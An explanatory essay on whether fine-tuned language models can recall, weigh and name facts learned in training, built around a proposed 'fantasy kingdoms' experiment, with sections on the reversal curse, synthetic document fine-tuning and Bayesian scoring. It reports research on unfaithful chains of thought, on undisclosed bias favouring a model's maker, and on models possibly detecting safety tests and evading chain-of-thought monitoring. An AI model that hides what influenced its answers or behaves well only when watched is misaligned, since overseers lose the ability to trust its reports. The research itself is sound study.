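# Can fine-tuned language models reason probabilistically over facts learned in training?

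## What is being asked, and what experiment would answer it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text and can later adjust its weights further by training it on a smaller, chosen set, which is called fine-tuning. Researchers use fine-tuning to teach models invented facts, such as the geography of a fictional country, because the model cannot have learned these facts earlier. They can then ask questions that depend on those facts without restating them. Some of these questions have no certain answer, only probabilities that are more or less reasonable. The question is whether the model can give a reasonable probability and say which of the facts it learned that probability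 is based on.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A user can also give a model a fact by typing it into the prompt. The prompt goes into the model's context window, the text that the model reads when it answers. Learning from this text is called in-context learning, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from training because it happens while the model is in use. It doesn't change the model's weights. The model can copy a fact from the prompt, and anyone who reads the prompt can see that the model had it. Fine-tuning instead spreads a fact's effect over many weights, and the model has to retrieve the fact without seeing it in the prompt, in response to a question that may share few words with the training sentences.

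A model may be unable to use a fact that it can recite. In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI described a test that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had run on GPT-4. The model knew the birth years of famous people such as George Orwell and Dwight Eisenhower. When it had to say which of two people was born first without writing out any steps, it did barely better than chance if the birth years fell within a ten-year range, and reached 71% accuracy if the range was 1900 to 1950. GPT-4 is long out of date and these figures are no guide to current models, but the gap between knowing two facts and using them together still applies.

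Letting a model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, makes a large difference. Once the model has written that Orwell was born in 1903 and Eisenhower in 1890, both dates are in the context window and the comparison is trivial.

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short primer (Evans, 2026), defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window. The reasoning may happen in the forward pass, the run through the network that produces each token, or earlier, during training. In the 2023 talk, Evans illustrated the second possibility with a chain of premises. A model that has learned that A implies B and that B implies C might retrieve both facts when someone asks about C, or it might already have combined them into one fact during training. With a hundred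 premises, the model is very unlikely to retrieve and combine them all when asked.

Evans notes that other definitions exist, and experiments with invented facts need a slightly wider one. When a fine-tuned model writes a chain of thought, its premises still come from its weights, but its reasoning is written out. The term can cover this case as long as we record whether the model was allowed to write out its reasoning.

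### Deduction, induction and abduction

In deduction, the conclusion follows from facts that the model already has. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing out any steps has presumably combined two facts in its forward pass, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the 1989 prize. Researchers often cannot rule out that the model memorised the answer, so they look for questions like this one, where memorisation seems very unlikely.

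Induction means inferring a pattern from many training examples, none of which states it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on input-output pairs from an unknown function. The model could then write the function, such as 3x + 2, in Python.

Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. If the lawn is wet, it has probably rained, unless the day is dry and there is a sprinkler on the grass. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of invented chatbots, without any samples of their replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, replies in German whatever the language of the question. The researchers then gave a model a conversation in which the assistant's replies were already in German, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time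 after one or more German replies, compared with 49% when there were no earlier replies. The next most frequent chatbot name appeared in under 1% of answers.

As Imran and colleagues point out, a deductive question has to contain a word that also occurs in the relevant fact, such as "Taylor Swift". The abductive form lacks this cue, since a German sentence doesn't contain the name "Pangolin". It is also the form closest to reasoning about probabilities, because the researchers treated the two rates as a prior and a posterior, the probabilities of a claim before and after the evidence. The result is fragile, though. GPT-4o failed with Albatross, a chatbot that gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and with Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels; after samples of Axolotl's style, it gave the right name less often than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability with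 any of the three. GPT-4o also leaned towards Pangolin from the start, since it gave that name, one of three, 49% of the time before seeing any evidence.

### Why unwritten reasoning matters

Evans argued in the talk that if models can reach new conclusions only by writing them out, people or other models can supervise them by reading their chain of thought and stopping dangerous plans as they form. Silent reasoning removes that safeguard and weakens another, which is keeping certain material out of the training data. If a developer deletes instructions for building weapons but leaves in the science and engineering, the model may be able to work out the instructions. Imran and colleagues add that a model might infer that it is undergoing a safety test and behave well during it.

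A model's omissions can also be a form of bias. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for the probability that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. In each version, the user mentioned a possible investment in one of six AI companies. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic makes, gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest in their chains of thought, but they rarely disclosed that it had changed the estimate. Some of the shift may not be bias, since a model could interpret the question as being about the named company's prospects. The biases across the whole study were also often small. Still, the user gets a forecast that depends partly on which company made the model, and the accompanying explanation does not disclose this.

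Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful to the degree that its stated reasons are the ones that led to its answer. Measuring faithfulness in full would require knowing what happens inside the network, so Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested one aspect that can be checked from outside. They added a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the cue. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the cue had changed the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, acknowledged such cues much more often than ordinary models did.

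### The fantasy kingdoms

Chua and Evans first posted this work in January 2025 as a research note on LessWrong, an online forum widely read in AI safety. A commenter suggested moving the cue from the prompt into the training data. The experiment would fine-tune a model on "synthetic facts", then test whether it could answer "nuanced probabilistic questions" and list all the facts that bear on them. One of the authors asked for an example of such a question.

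In the commenter's example, an experimenter writes a dataset about the geography and military capabilities of several fantasy kingdoms, then makes a copy in which every city in one kingdom is renamed to something like "Necross" or "Deathville". The experimenter trains one model on each dataset and asks both how likely that kingdom is to go to war. Only the city names differ between the datasets, so if the model trained on the copy gives a higher probability, the names are the likely cause. If that model's chain of thought never mentions that the cities sound like a necromancer's, its stated reasoning is unfaithful.

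A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and others makes it plausible that a few names could shift a forecast. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), they trained a model to give bird names from the 19th century, and it began to behave as if it belonged to the 19th century in general.

The design needs some filling in before anyone could run it. Two rounds of fine-tuning rarely produce identical models, so a gap between one pair could be chance, and the experimenter would want several models of each kind. Single answers are a problem too, because the second model might have predicted war whatever the cities were called. Betley and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their prompts, and estimated the share of answers that the cue must have moved:

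share moved = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the rate of the favoured answer without the cue and p₁ is the rate with it. The formula assumes that every answer influenced by the cue is the favoured one. In a hypothetical example, models trained on the original predict war in 40 answers out of 100, and models trained on the copy do so in 55. The formula gives 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so the names influenced about 25 answers in every 100. If only 10 of the 55 predictions of war mention the names, at least 15 answers were influenced without acknowledging it. The number is higher if any of the 10 mentions came from answers that the names did not influence.

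The author who had asked for the example replied that the group had already done something similar in *Connecting the Dots*, where models could state functions that were only implicit in their training data. The author conceded that the ability was imperfect and that models still needed to improve a lot, and said more work was coming on models that describe behaviour they have learned. That work was probably *Tell Me About Yourself*, which Evans posted on 22 January, a week after the note.

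That reply answers the proposal only in part. A model that writes down 3x + 2 has reported something it learned, but in the kingdoms experiment it would have to report which learned facts changed a particular forecast, and it might be able to do the first without the second. If the model doesn't mention the names, that is also harder to interpret than in the Stanford professor example, where the professor's opinion is in the prompt while the model writes its explanation. A model trained on the copy never saw the kingdom under its old names, so it can't compare them with the new ones. It may have learned to associate the kingdom with danger without recalling the names when it writes about war. The higher probability also wouldn't have to be a mistake, since in a fantasy setting a city's being called Deathville is fair evidence about the people who live there. The explanation would be unfaithful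 only because it left out the names' influence.

### Recalling, weighing and naming

The experiment tests three abilities at once. The model has to recall what it learned about the kingdom, weigh those facts to reach a probability, and name the facts it used. A model's credence in a claim is the probability it gives that claim. Researchers can measure it by comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next token, or by asking the model to state a number, and the two results may differ.

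If a model's credence in war stays at 50% however large the kingdom's army is, the model may be unable to weigh military strength, or it may not have retained the army's size, in which case 50% is a reasonable answer. Asking for the army's size directly only partly distinguishes these explanations, since GPT-4 could give both birth years and still fail to compare them. A better check is to put the facts in the prompt and ask for the probability again. If the credence now changes with the army's size, the model can weigh such facts but has trouble retrieving them from its weights. If it stays at 50%, the model cannot do the task even with the facts in the prompt, so its failure after fine-tuning is not evidence of a problem specific to learned facts.

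A chain of thought that omits the city names is just as ambiguous. The names may have had no effect on the forecast, in which case the omission is accurate; Chua and Evans counted only switched answers for this reason. Or the names may have had an effect but the model could not retrieve them, and an observer could easily mistake this failure of recall for concealment. The model may also mention an influence in one place and omit it in another. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) documents this for hints in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, acknowledged a hint in its thinking and then answered the user with only the letter "B", while DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in its answer too. In other cases, models made up subject-matter reasons for the option that the hint suggested. An experimenter who reads only final answers would record all of these omissions as failures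 to name the cue, although some of the models had named it in their thinking.

The opposite error is to credit a model with probabilistic reasoning because it lists the relevant facts. It might cite the army, the mountain passes and the sinister city names, but state a probability that none of them affected. To test whether a fact affected the probability, the experimenter has to check whether another model that never learned that fact gives a different one.

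## How are invented facts taught, and how can one tell that they were learned?

The training texts in the kingdoms experiment could be single sentences, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", or tens of thousands of news articles and textbook passages that treat the same fact as true. This choice affects whether the model can do more with a fact than recite it.

### Bare statements and the reversal curse

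A model trained on a plain statement usually learns to complete it but often can't recall it in the reverse direction, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model can name what she directed but may not be able to name the director when given the title.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, reproduced the effect in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using fictional celebrities made up by Lukas Berglund and others. In the training data, the name always came before the description for one group of celebrities, while another group appeared in both orders. The researchers then gave the model a description from the first group and compared the probabilities it gave to four names. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about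 25%, the rate expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, it scored almost zero because it always favoured names that had come after a description in training. When the researchers put the whole training set in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, the model answered nearly every question correctly.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the standard explanation. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to produce B after A. A reverse question requires it to produce A after B, which the sentence does not directly train.

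*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network with one layer. After training on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", the network gives every candidate the same score when asked for Bob's wife. Of all the weights that would fit the training data, training tends towards those that are smallest by a certain mathematical measure. Adding sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", changes which weights are smallest, so that they also contain the link from Bob to Alice. In a pretrained model with a billion weights, adding such sentences raised success on reverse questions from near zero to 50%.

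Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on four datasets and found scores near 0% on reverse questions, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions. Models did better when they were trained to read a copy of a sentence with some words blanked out and then produce the whole sentence. To fill in a blank at the start, the model has to use the words that come later. With this method, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 45% of the reverse questions about celebrities and 16.7% of those about nonsense words. When the researchers never blanked out the name that came first, the score fell back to 0%.

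They also checked whether the model now stored each fact once, in a form it could use in both directions, and found little sign of this. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to an unrelated fact. The model had probably stored the two separately, although a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection. The models were small, so the largest current ones may behave differently.

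The word order of the training sentences could distort the result of the kingdoms experiment. A question about war mentions the kingdom, so the model has to recall the kingdom's cities, but a sentence that begins "Necross is a city in" teaches it to recall the kingdom from the city. A model trained only on such sentences might place Necross in the right kingdom when someone mentions the city, yet fail to recall the city when forecasting a war. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the city's name had no influence on the forecast. Writing every fact in both orders avoids this problem.

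### Paraphrases and worked inferences

Rewording each fact several times may achieve little. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 pairs of facts, each giving a country's capital and the animal that the capital is famous for. They wrote every fact in ten wordings and fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on these statements. The models answered direct questions perfectly but did much worse on everything else.

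Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned only which words appear together. They tested this by comparing the probability the models assigned to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that had learned the fact should assign a much lower probability in the second case, but these models assigned nearly the same probability in both. An experimenter who took that probability as the model's credence would be measuring word association.

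The researchers then wrote a second set of texts that linked the names only indirectly. A passage might assign colours to several cities and then give the colour of the country's capital, so the model had to use the colour to connect the city with the country. Models trained on these passages did distinguish "is" from "is not". The table shows how Llama 3 8B (eight billion weights) performed after each kind of training.

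| Question | Plain statements, ten wordings | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with four animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which runs faster, Copperton's animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

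Guessing would get about half of the questions about speed right, so 65% is a weak result. The 52.5% on reverse questions is better than the reversal curse would suggest, perhaps because there were only 20 cities and the prompt included five worked examples. Llama 3 70B, a larger model, did no better on the last kind of question. It scored 35% after training on the plain statements, although the researchers used a lighter form of fine-tuning for it.

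The two kinds of learning also seem to occur in different parts of the network. The researchers undid the effects of fine-tuning one layer at a time. After training on plain statements, the direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers. The multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts the model had trained on.

These models date from 2024, but Lampinen and colleagues found a similar gap a year later and proposed a remedy. They invented 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on real ones, and described them in 2,200 short articles, with nonsense words in place of nouns, verbs and adjectives. A model that reads "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" should conclude that gruds are rony. Gemini generally answered such questions better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

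The researchers therefore used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset together with one document and asked what followed from combining them. After fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences, Gemini did about as well on the celebrities as it had with everything in the prompt, and often better in the nonsense world. Questions about a category stayed hard under every method when the training data gave only the larger category it belonged to.

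Even without the added inferences, fine-tuning produced a few correct reversals in the nonsense world. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts can help. A model trained on "birds include eagles", but not on the reverse, may still infer "eagles are a type of bird" if it was also trained on the fact that eagles have wings. Facts about an invented kingdom's army, borders and history might help a model reverse other facts about the kingdom in the same way.

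Worked inferences can also spoil a test of reasoning. If they include the conclusion that a kingdom with a large army will probably attack, the model can repeat that conclusion without inferring it. The added material can safely include rewordings and reversals of single facts, but it must leave out the inference being tested.

### Questions and answers

It seems natural to train the model on questions and answers, since the experimenter will eventually ask it questions. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not* with false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They generated conversations that reinforced each claim. In one, a user designing a course for apprentice chefs asked for reading on baking temperatures, and the assistant presented 450°F as the professional standard.

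Developers normally train a model only on the assistant's side of a conversation. When Slocum and colleagues trained models this way, the models accepted the claims less often than models trained on documents. Training on both sides removed the difference. But the more closely the training questions resemble the test questions, the more likely it is that the model is just repeating an answer.

### Synthetic documents

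Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a claim by training a model on many machine-written documents that treat it as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. A language model helps with the remaining steps:

1. It condenses the description into a set of key facts.
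2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles.
3. It turns each type into several specific ideas.
4. It writes several documents for each idea.
5. It criticises and revises every document.

Wang and colleagues normally trained on 40,000 documents. They first reported that revising the documents made a large difference, but later found that a bug had made the unrevised documents unusually poor. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

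Slocum and colleagues used almost the same procedure, but they also put a fixed tag at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these additions, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. Their documents averaged about 500 tokens, so a full set came to 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Anthropic also uses the technique outside experiments, training Claude on documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow.

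Far fewer documents can be enough. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and models typically began to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000. For plausible claims, repeating a small set many times worked about as well as using a large one. Less plausible claims needed more variety. One such claim was that human reviewers always ignore code that follows a certain kind of comment. Cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, reduced the share of answers that fitted this claim from 80% to 50%.

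The documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and never contradicted the description. Quoting famous institutions, made-up ones or none made no difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of the description with documents written from a growing number of different instructions. The paraphrases did about as well as the more varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests where the claim mattered only indirectly. Direct questions are therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has learned a fact well enough to use it in a forecast.

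### How deep the belief goes

Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true in a wide range of situations. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. They tested for belief with two kinds of multiple-choice question and an open question. In their hardest test, they showed the model descriptions of both the true and the false version of the claim and asked which was more likely.

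These tests can disagree. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve a physics problem, but chose the true law when given descriptions of both.

Slocum and colleagues developed a broader measure, belief depth, with three criteria: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether the claim survives challenge, and whether the network represents it the same way as things the model already knew. They tested 24 false claims, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and some were about earlier events. Others were plausible technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and the rest contradicted basic knowledge, such as the false law of gravity. For comparison, they also put each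 claim in a prompt and tried editing specific weights directly.

To test whether models used the false claims in related tasks, they asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations based on several assumptions. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect bakery ovens to wear out faster, which should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also asked about consequences of the claim without mentioning it, and set practical tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well, except for the most implausible claims in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, often teaching the model one aspect of a claim but not its consequences.

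The Fermi estimates come closest to what the kingdoms experiment needs, since a learned fact has to change a number that nobody taught the model. But the judge decided only which version of the claim an estimate fitted better, not whether the budget rose by a reasonable amount, so a model could pass and still give the fact far too much weight.

Prompting and training on documents had both done well, but their results differed when the models were challenged. The researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that supported the invented claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against it over four turns. Models that had the claim only in a prompt often gave it up. Those trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to convince Claude of it. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, think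 for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

As a control, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but badly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Such challenges are needed because direct questions alone would not have distinguished pretence from belief.

For the third criterion, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. One probe, trained on general knowledge to tell true statements from false ones, classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or documents, except for the most implausible. The researchers also taught 20 true and 20 false claims to Llama 3.1 8B and used a stricter probe to look for any consistent difference between the two. It identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events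 after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe identified a claim as false, the model may not have disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on that.

The claims the model failed to learn were mostly ones that contradicted basic knowledge. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted fairly well whether it would learn the claim, better than the model's rating of the claim's plausibility did. Facts about an invented kingdom contradict nothing the model has already learned, so they should be among the easier ones to teach.

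### Checks before asking for a probability

Given these results, the experimenter has to run four checks before asking the model about war. One is whether the model can recall the facts in new wording. The questions should use words and formats that were absent from the training texts, and some should require a fact without asking for it. For example, an experimenter could ask which of two kingdoms would need more food for its soldiers, instead of how large each army is. Negated questions also help, because the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on plain statements could answer direct questions and still fail to distinguish "is" from "is not".

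A test of recall needs separate questions for each direction. The model should identify the kingdom Necross belongs to, and include Necross when asked to list that kingdom's cities. The second question matters more here because a forecast of war starts from the kingdom.

The model should also keep to the fact when someone challenges it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested an alternative to synthetic document fine-tuning that doesn't need further training for each new fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each fact in a tag in the prompt, so that it would treat any new fact in the tag as true. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that went along with the fact rose from 9% to 86%. But when they asked the model whether it was sure of an answer and then told it that authoritative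 sources contradicted the answer, it held on to facts less well than models trained on documents about a single fact.

If a model abandons a fact when challenged, its weak belief in that fact can distort a probability even in a test that doesn't challenge it. Suppose a model would give an 80% chance of war if the kingdom's army were large and 20% if it were small, but it sees only a 50% chance that the army is large. Its overall probability of war should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. An experimenter who assumes that the model fully accepts the fact would expect 80%, and would take the 50% as a failure to weigh the fact.

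The model should also be tested on the same questions before fine-tuning, because it may get many of them right by guessing. Wang and colleagues found that models that hadn't been fine-tuned beat the 25% expected by chance on four-option questions, because the wording gave some answers away. Such models also often preferred the false version of recent events. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which these events hadn't happened, seemed more likely.

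The original model isn't a sufficient control, because fine-tuning changes more than the fact it is meant to teach. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and newly invented entities such as the Ondari River. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, though their scores on three standard tests of general ability did not decline. If a fine-tuned model gives a different probability of war from the original model, some of the difference may therefore come from other effects of fine-tuning rather than from the fact. The kingdoms design largely avoids this problem because it compares two fine-tuned models.

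Invented names cause a similar problem, since a name can carry information that nobody meant to teach. "Copperton" suggests mining, and Andoria is the home of the blue-skinned Andorians in *Star Trek*. If such a name changes the model's forecast, the experimenter may attribute the change to a fact the model learned. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this with nonsense words of four or five letters that sound like English. Before fine-tuning, Gemini scored near chance on their simpler tests, so the words revealed little about the answers. However, on one set of comparisons between nonsense creatures, having the facts in the prompt helped less than it had with the celebrities, and the researchers suggest that the strange words may interfere with reasoning.

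Before fine-tuning, an experimenter can screen city names by asking the model how likely a kingdom is to go to war, changing only the names of its cities, and keeping the names that don't change the answer. In the kingdoms experiment, the sinister names should fail this screening because their effect is being tested, but the names they replace should pass. If the original city were called "Peacehaven", the name might lower the forecast probability of war, and the comparison would then make "Deathville" look more influential than it is.

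## What is the right probability, and can models work it out from a prompt?

Once a model has passed these checks, the experimenter can ask it how likely war is. To judge an answer of 40%, the experimenter needs a correct probability to compare it with. Most questions about an invented kingdom don't have one, but the experimenter can calculate one with Bayes' theorem if they describe the invented world in enough detail.

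### Fleets and pacts

Suppose that 20% of the kingdoms in an invented world go to war in a given decade. Of the kingdoms that went to war, 60% had built a fleet beforehand, compared with 15% of those that stayed at peace. Only 30% of the warring kingdoms had signed a pact with a neighbour, compared with 60% of the peaceful ones. Fleets and pacts are independent given war or peace, which means that warring kingdoms with a fleet signed pacts as often as warring kingdoms without one, and the same holds among peaceful kingdoms. How likely is a kingdom with both a fleet and a pact to go to war?

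The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The 20% is the base rate, which is how common war is before anyone considers the evidence about a particular kingdom, and it gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is among warring kingdoms divided by how common it is among peaceful ones:

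odds after the evidence = odds before it × ratio for the fleet × ratio for the pact

The ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 for the fleet and 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for the pact. The odds are therefore 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability is 0.5 / 1.5, or one in three. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 kingdoms, 200 go to war, and 36 of these have both a fleet and a pact. Of the 800 peaceful kingdoms, 72 have both. So 36 of the 108 kingdoms with both go to war.

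With these numbers, each of the likeliest mistakes leads to a different answer.

| What the model does | Odds of war | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Uses no evidence | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Forgets the pact | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Forgets the fleet | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.11 |
| Ignores the base rate | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.67 |

A single answer can have more than one explanation. An answer of 0.50 could come from a model that ignores pacts or from one that has learned nothing about this world. An answer of 0.67 could come from a model that ignores the base rate or from one that has learned the rates for pacts the wrong way round, since 0.25 × 4 × 2 also gives odds of 2. More questions can separate these cases. If the question mentions a pact but no fleet, a model that ignores pacts should answer 0.20, while one that has learned nothing would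 still answer 0.50. If the question mentions a fleet but no pact, a model that ignores the base rate should answer 0.80, while one that has reversed the rates for pacts should give the correct answer, 0.50.

### What the target takes for granted

An experimenter could easily forget to say that the two signs are independent. Without that assumption, the percentages allow any probability from 0 to 1. They could hold even if no warring kingdom had both a fleet and a pact, in which case a kingdom with both is certain to stay at peace. They could also hold if no peaceful kingdom had both, in which case a kingdom with both is certain to go to war.

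A milder version of this problem appears in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026). They showed models a table of past cases, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, and asked about a new case. They also told the models the penalties for a false alarm and a missed case, asked them to choose an action, and measured how far the average penalty exceeded that of the best possible choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably count only the past cases whose features matched the new case exactly.

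When the researchers rescored the same answers against that count, the average loss fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. For GPT-5.5, with five features and a medium amount of reasoning, the loss fell from 0.021 to about zero. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's apparent error came from a different but defensible reading of the table.

A model's background beliefs also affect what it should conclude. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black. Its strength as evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far has been black and the apple is the last unseen object in the world, it proves the claim, but if billions of objects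 remain, it is almost no evidence. Two people with different beliefs about how many objects remain can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

A language model is trained on texts about many real and fictional wars, so its prior probability that a kingdom goes to war may be higher than 20%. If its prior is 40% and it weighs the fleet and the pact correctly, it will answer 0.57. An experimenter who expects 0.33 will count this as a reasoning error, although the model only started from a different prior. When the training texts contain no rates, as in the original proposal about Necross and Deathville, nobody can say exactly what the answer should be. Hase and colleagues give a similar example. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change our credence that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much.

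One solution is to state every rate and tell the model to use nothing else. Another is to train a small model from scratch so that it has no other knowledge, as Hase and colleagues did with facts from Wikidata. The kingdoms experiment instead compares two models whose training data differ in one fact, which largely avoids the need to know the right probability for either model.

Suppose one model learns that a kingdom has a fleet and a pact, while another learns only about the pact. If both start from a 0.2 probability of war, the right answers are 0.33 and 0.11, or odds of 0.5 and 0.125. If both start from 0.4, the right answers are 0.57 and 0.25, or odds of 1.33 and 0.33. The first model's odds are four times the second's in both cases, because the starting odds multiply both results and cancel in the ratio. The experimenter can therefore check for a factor of four without knowing the starting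 probability. Subtracting the probabilities doesn't work as well, because the difference changes with the starting probability, from 0.22 to 0.32 here.

The factor of four still depends on the models having learned how common fleets are among warring and peaceful kingdoms. If the training data don't show this, the experimenter can only check whether the fleet moved the answer in a sensible direction. The two models could also differ by exactly the right factor and both still greatly overestimate the chance of war.

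### Two ways to read a credence

An experimenter has to choose whether to measure a model's credence by next-token probabilities or by stated numbers. Hase and colleagues point out that someone trying to change a credence faces the same choice, and that it isn't clear which to target.

Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" works well when the model answers immediately, but less well after a chain of thought. Once a model has written that war is unlikely, it may be almost certain to answer "no", even if its reasoning put the chance of war at one in three.

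Asking the model to state a number avoids that problem but introduces other distortions. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3 8B for answers between 0 and 100 and examined the probability it gave to each whole number. The probability was concentrated on certain numbers, such as multiples of ten. Such a model would rarely answer "33", even if its answers were right on average. The probability-weighted mean of all the numbers was more accurate than the single most probable number, so an experimenter should either use the full distribution or average many sampled answers.

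Decisions offer a check on both. If a false alarm carries a penalty of 3 and a missed war a penalty of 7, a kingdom should prepare for war whenever the chance of it is above 30%. Sun and colleagues asked for decisions at nine such thresholds, from 10% to 90%. A consistent model prepares when the threshold is below its credence and not when it is above, so the point where it switches reveals the credence behind its choices. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning always had a single switching point, usually close to the probability it stated. Qwen 3.6, a smaller open-weight model, was less consistent when it answered without reasoning. It switched back and forth in more than half of the cases with three or five features, so no single credence could explain its choices.

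### How to score an answer

The simplest measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's probability and the correct one. For the kingdom with a fleet and a pact, a model that uses no evidence is off by 0.13, and a model that uses the fleet but not the pact is off by 0.17. The model that uses no evidence scores better because the fleet and the pact partly cancel out, which leaves the correct probability fairly close to the base rate.

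Asking about all four kinds of kingdom corrects this. The right answers are 0.33 with a fleet and a pact, 0.64 with only a fleet, 0.06 with only a pact, and 0.17 with neither. The mean absolute error is 0.19 for a model that always outputs 0.20 and 0.10 for a model that ignores only the pacts.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole probability distributions and penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If p is the correct probability of each outcome and q is the model's, the divergence is

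KL = sum over all outcomes of p × ln(p / q)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match. When the correct chance of war is one in three, an answer of 0.11 scores 0.17 and an answer of 0.01 scores 0.91. An answer of zero scores infinity, because the model has ruled out something that may well happen. Under mean absolute error, answers of 0.01 and zero get almost the same score.

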